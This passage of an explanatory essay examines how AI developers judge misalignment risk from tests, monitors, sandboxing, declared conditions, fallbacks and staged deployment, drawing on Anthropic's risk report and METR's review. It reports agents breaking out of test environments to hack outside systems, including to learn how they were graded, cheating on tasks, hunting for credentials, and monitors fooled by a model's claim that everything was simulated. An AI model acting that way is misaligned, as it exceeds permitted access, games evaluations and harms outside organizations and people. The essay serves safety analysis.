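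odds of a fault after clean tests = odds beforehand × (1 − D).

If D is 95 percent, clean tests reduce the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If D is 50 percent, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. Claim 1 is in effect a reason to think D is high, but it is hard to check independently because a model that could conceal its behavior might also conceal its ability to do so. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

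This year's hacking incidents mainly affect the fourth claim. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, so covert ability doesn't explain why its tests failed to predict the incidents. None of the tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated. When a fault appears only in particular contexts, D can be low simply because no test has recreated them.

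The fifth claim rightly separates reversible from irreversible harms. For reversible harm, the report argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts and that monitors would catch at least one. If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching at least one in 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. A catch helps only if the harm from the earlier attempts can be undone. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but some are not.

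Anthropic found an example of a shared fault when it ran one of its monitors on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50 percent. The same mistaken argument accompanied the model's harmful actions and made the monitor much less likely to flag them. Butler and Finelli warned of such faults in software.

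SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August edition raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" and that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, Anthropic had described those incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had appeared to think their targets were part of a simulation. But in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

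### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report but agreed that the risk is low. These views are consistent because there may be other grounds for thinking the risk is low, such as the limited abilities of current models. But those grounds could disappear as models improve, and a flawed method might not detect the change.

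Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its stated evidence, but could not independently check that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

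In March, METR reviewed an earlier argument of this kind, about Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted report and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). For the hacking incidents, Anthropic has given METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. With that access, METR could test the evidence as well as the reasoning.

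### Limiting what an agent can reach

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the year's incidents mainly as security failures. In their main example, OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that control methods already known at the time would have prevented this incident. Many AI safety researchers instead regard such cases as alignment failures that will become worse as models improve.

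They don't think the problem is solved, since controlling more capable agents will require new methods, better tools and companies willing to use them. But they expect developers to achieve more by spending an extra dollar on control than on alignment. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

Restricting an agent's access helps when its behavior is hard to predict. If an agent can't reach the internet, a developer doesn't need to know what it would do there. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the isolation failed because of an ordinary configuration mistake, so developers must also estimate how reliable their barriers are. Developers can block internet access during a test, but many agents need real access to do their jobs, such as buying supplies online.

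Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents support their view that AI risks develop gradually. The agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is some evidence that developers will see warning signs before a disaster. But developers can notice the signs late. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four hacking incidents, which took place in January and came to light only in August. The false police tip went undetected and unreported for about two months. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

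### Declared conditions

Some industries prohibit operation in untested conditions. An aircraft's flight manual sets limits on speed, weight and altitude, and pilots must stay within them. California requires developers of driverless cars to specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as types of road and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. Developers must also design the car so that it won't drive itself in other conditions.

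An AI developer could likewise approve a model for, say, programming tasks of up to two hours in a closed environment with a stated list of permitted systems. This would at least make clear which uses the test results support. Longer tasks or new tools would need further testing.

Declared conditions are only useful if somebody checks that they hold. In all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents, the prompt included a false statement that there was no internet access. A list of conditions can also be incomplete. In the police tip case, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

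Choosing the right test conditions is also harder for a language model than for an aircraft. Engineers know from physics that airspeed and weight matter. Developers have no comparable theory that would have predicted that one sentence about accepted code could raise cheating from 6 to 44 percent, as it did in Vaid's experiment.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Developers can add software that checks for situations outside the declared conditions, but its alarms are hard to use when those situations are very rare. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 is outside the conditions, and the software flags 90 percent of those tasks and 1 percent of ordinary ones. In a million tasks, it will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 will be correct, so people may stop paying attention to them.

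A detector must also measure something that distinguishes new conditions from familiar ones. A detector that measured only air pressure would not have flagged the cyclones withheld from FourCastNet's training. Similarly, a detector that checked only an agent's commands would miss its move from a test network to the real internet if the commands stayed the same.

Anthropic tested three existing systems on the transcripts of three incidents and measured the share of steps that each system would have flagged or blocked.

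| System | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Check on each action of a coding agent | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Later review of the transcript | about 1% | caught the incident, no share given | about 50% of the attack |

Only the classifiers for hacking requests had a high rate in every case, and testers can't use those in a hacking exercise because they flag the exercise itself. The second system may have blocked so little of the internal model's work because the run looked much like an ordinary exercise. All three also had an advantage because the incidents were already known when Anthropic chose to test them, and the next incident may look different.

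### Falling back to something safer

When a detector raises an alarm, the system needs a safe fallback. A driverless car can pull over, and an agent can stop and ask a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it from running, ends the task and alerts a human.

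Stopping is safe in a test but may not be in real work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records can leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Developers therefore have to design a safe stopping point for each kind of task, and some tasks may not have one.

The fallback can also fail when it is needed. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the exercise had become impossible and tried to end it. A configuration error kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but in between it explored its surroundings and broke into another organization's machine. A fallback that operators rarely use also has little test data. By the rule of three, showing that it fails less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 activations without a failure, in conditions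 like those in which it will be needed.

Blocking one action may not stop a model from pursuing the same plan. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with blocking turned on, the model often tried similar actions and was blocked again. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when given three steps earlier.

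### Widening use in stages

Staged release is the only one of these measures that collects data from real use. A developer starts with a few users, low-value tasks or limited permissions, looks for failures, and allows wider use if the results are good. Each stage provides data on some of the conditions that had not been sampled before.

The results of one stage don't guarantee a safe next stage. By the rule of three, the failure rate after n clean uses could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, the expected number of failures could then be as high as

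10n × 3/n = 30.

It is acceptable to learn about a fault from thirty wrongly formatted invoices, but not from thirty deleted databases, and some kinds of failure would be unacceptable even once. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but each stage usually gives agents more access or harder work, and may expose them to more of each other's output.

The main weakness of staged use is that developers can learn in time only from mild failures. A developer can correct a fault after a false tip ends up in a spam folder, but a failure that destroys the company or irreversibly harms other people reveals the fault too late to prevent the damage. If a few very severe failures account for most of the harm, as the costs of coding agents suggest they might, a series of successful stages can leave most of the risk untested.

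Mild failures can still be a warning of severe ones if both come from the same process, as with small and large floods. The hacking incidents partly fit this pattern. Before the incidents, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, including a case in which a model searched for users' credentials. But its pre-release tests did not show how severe these faults could become.
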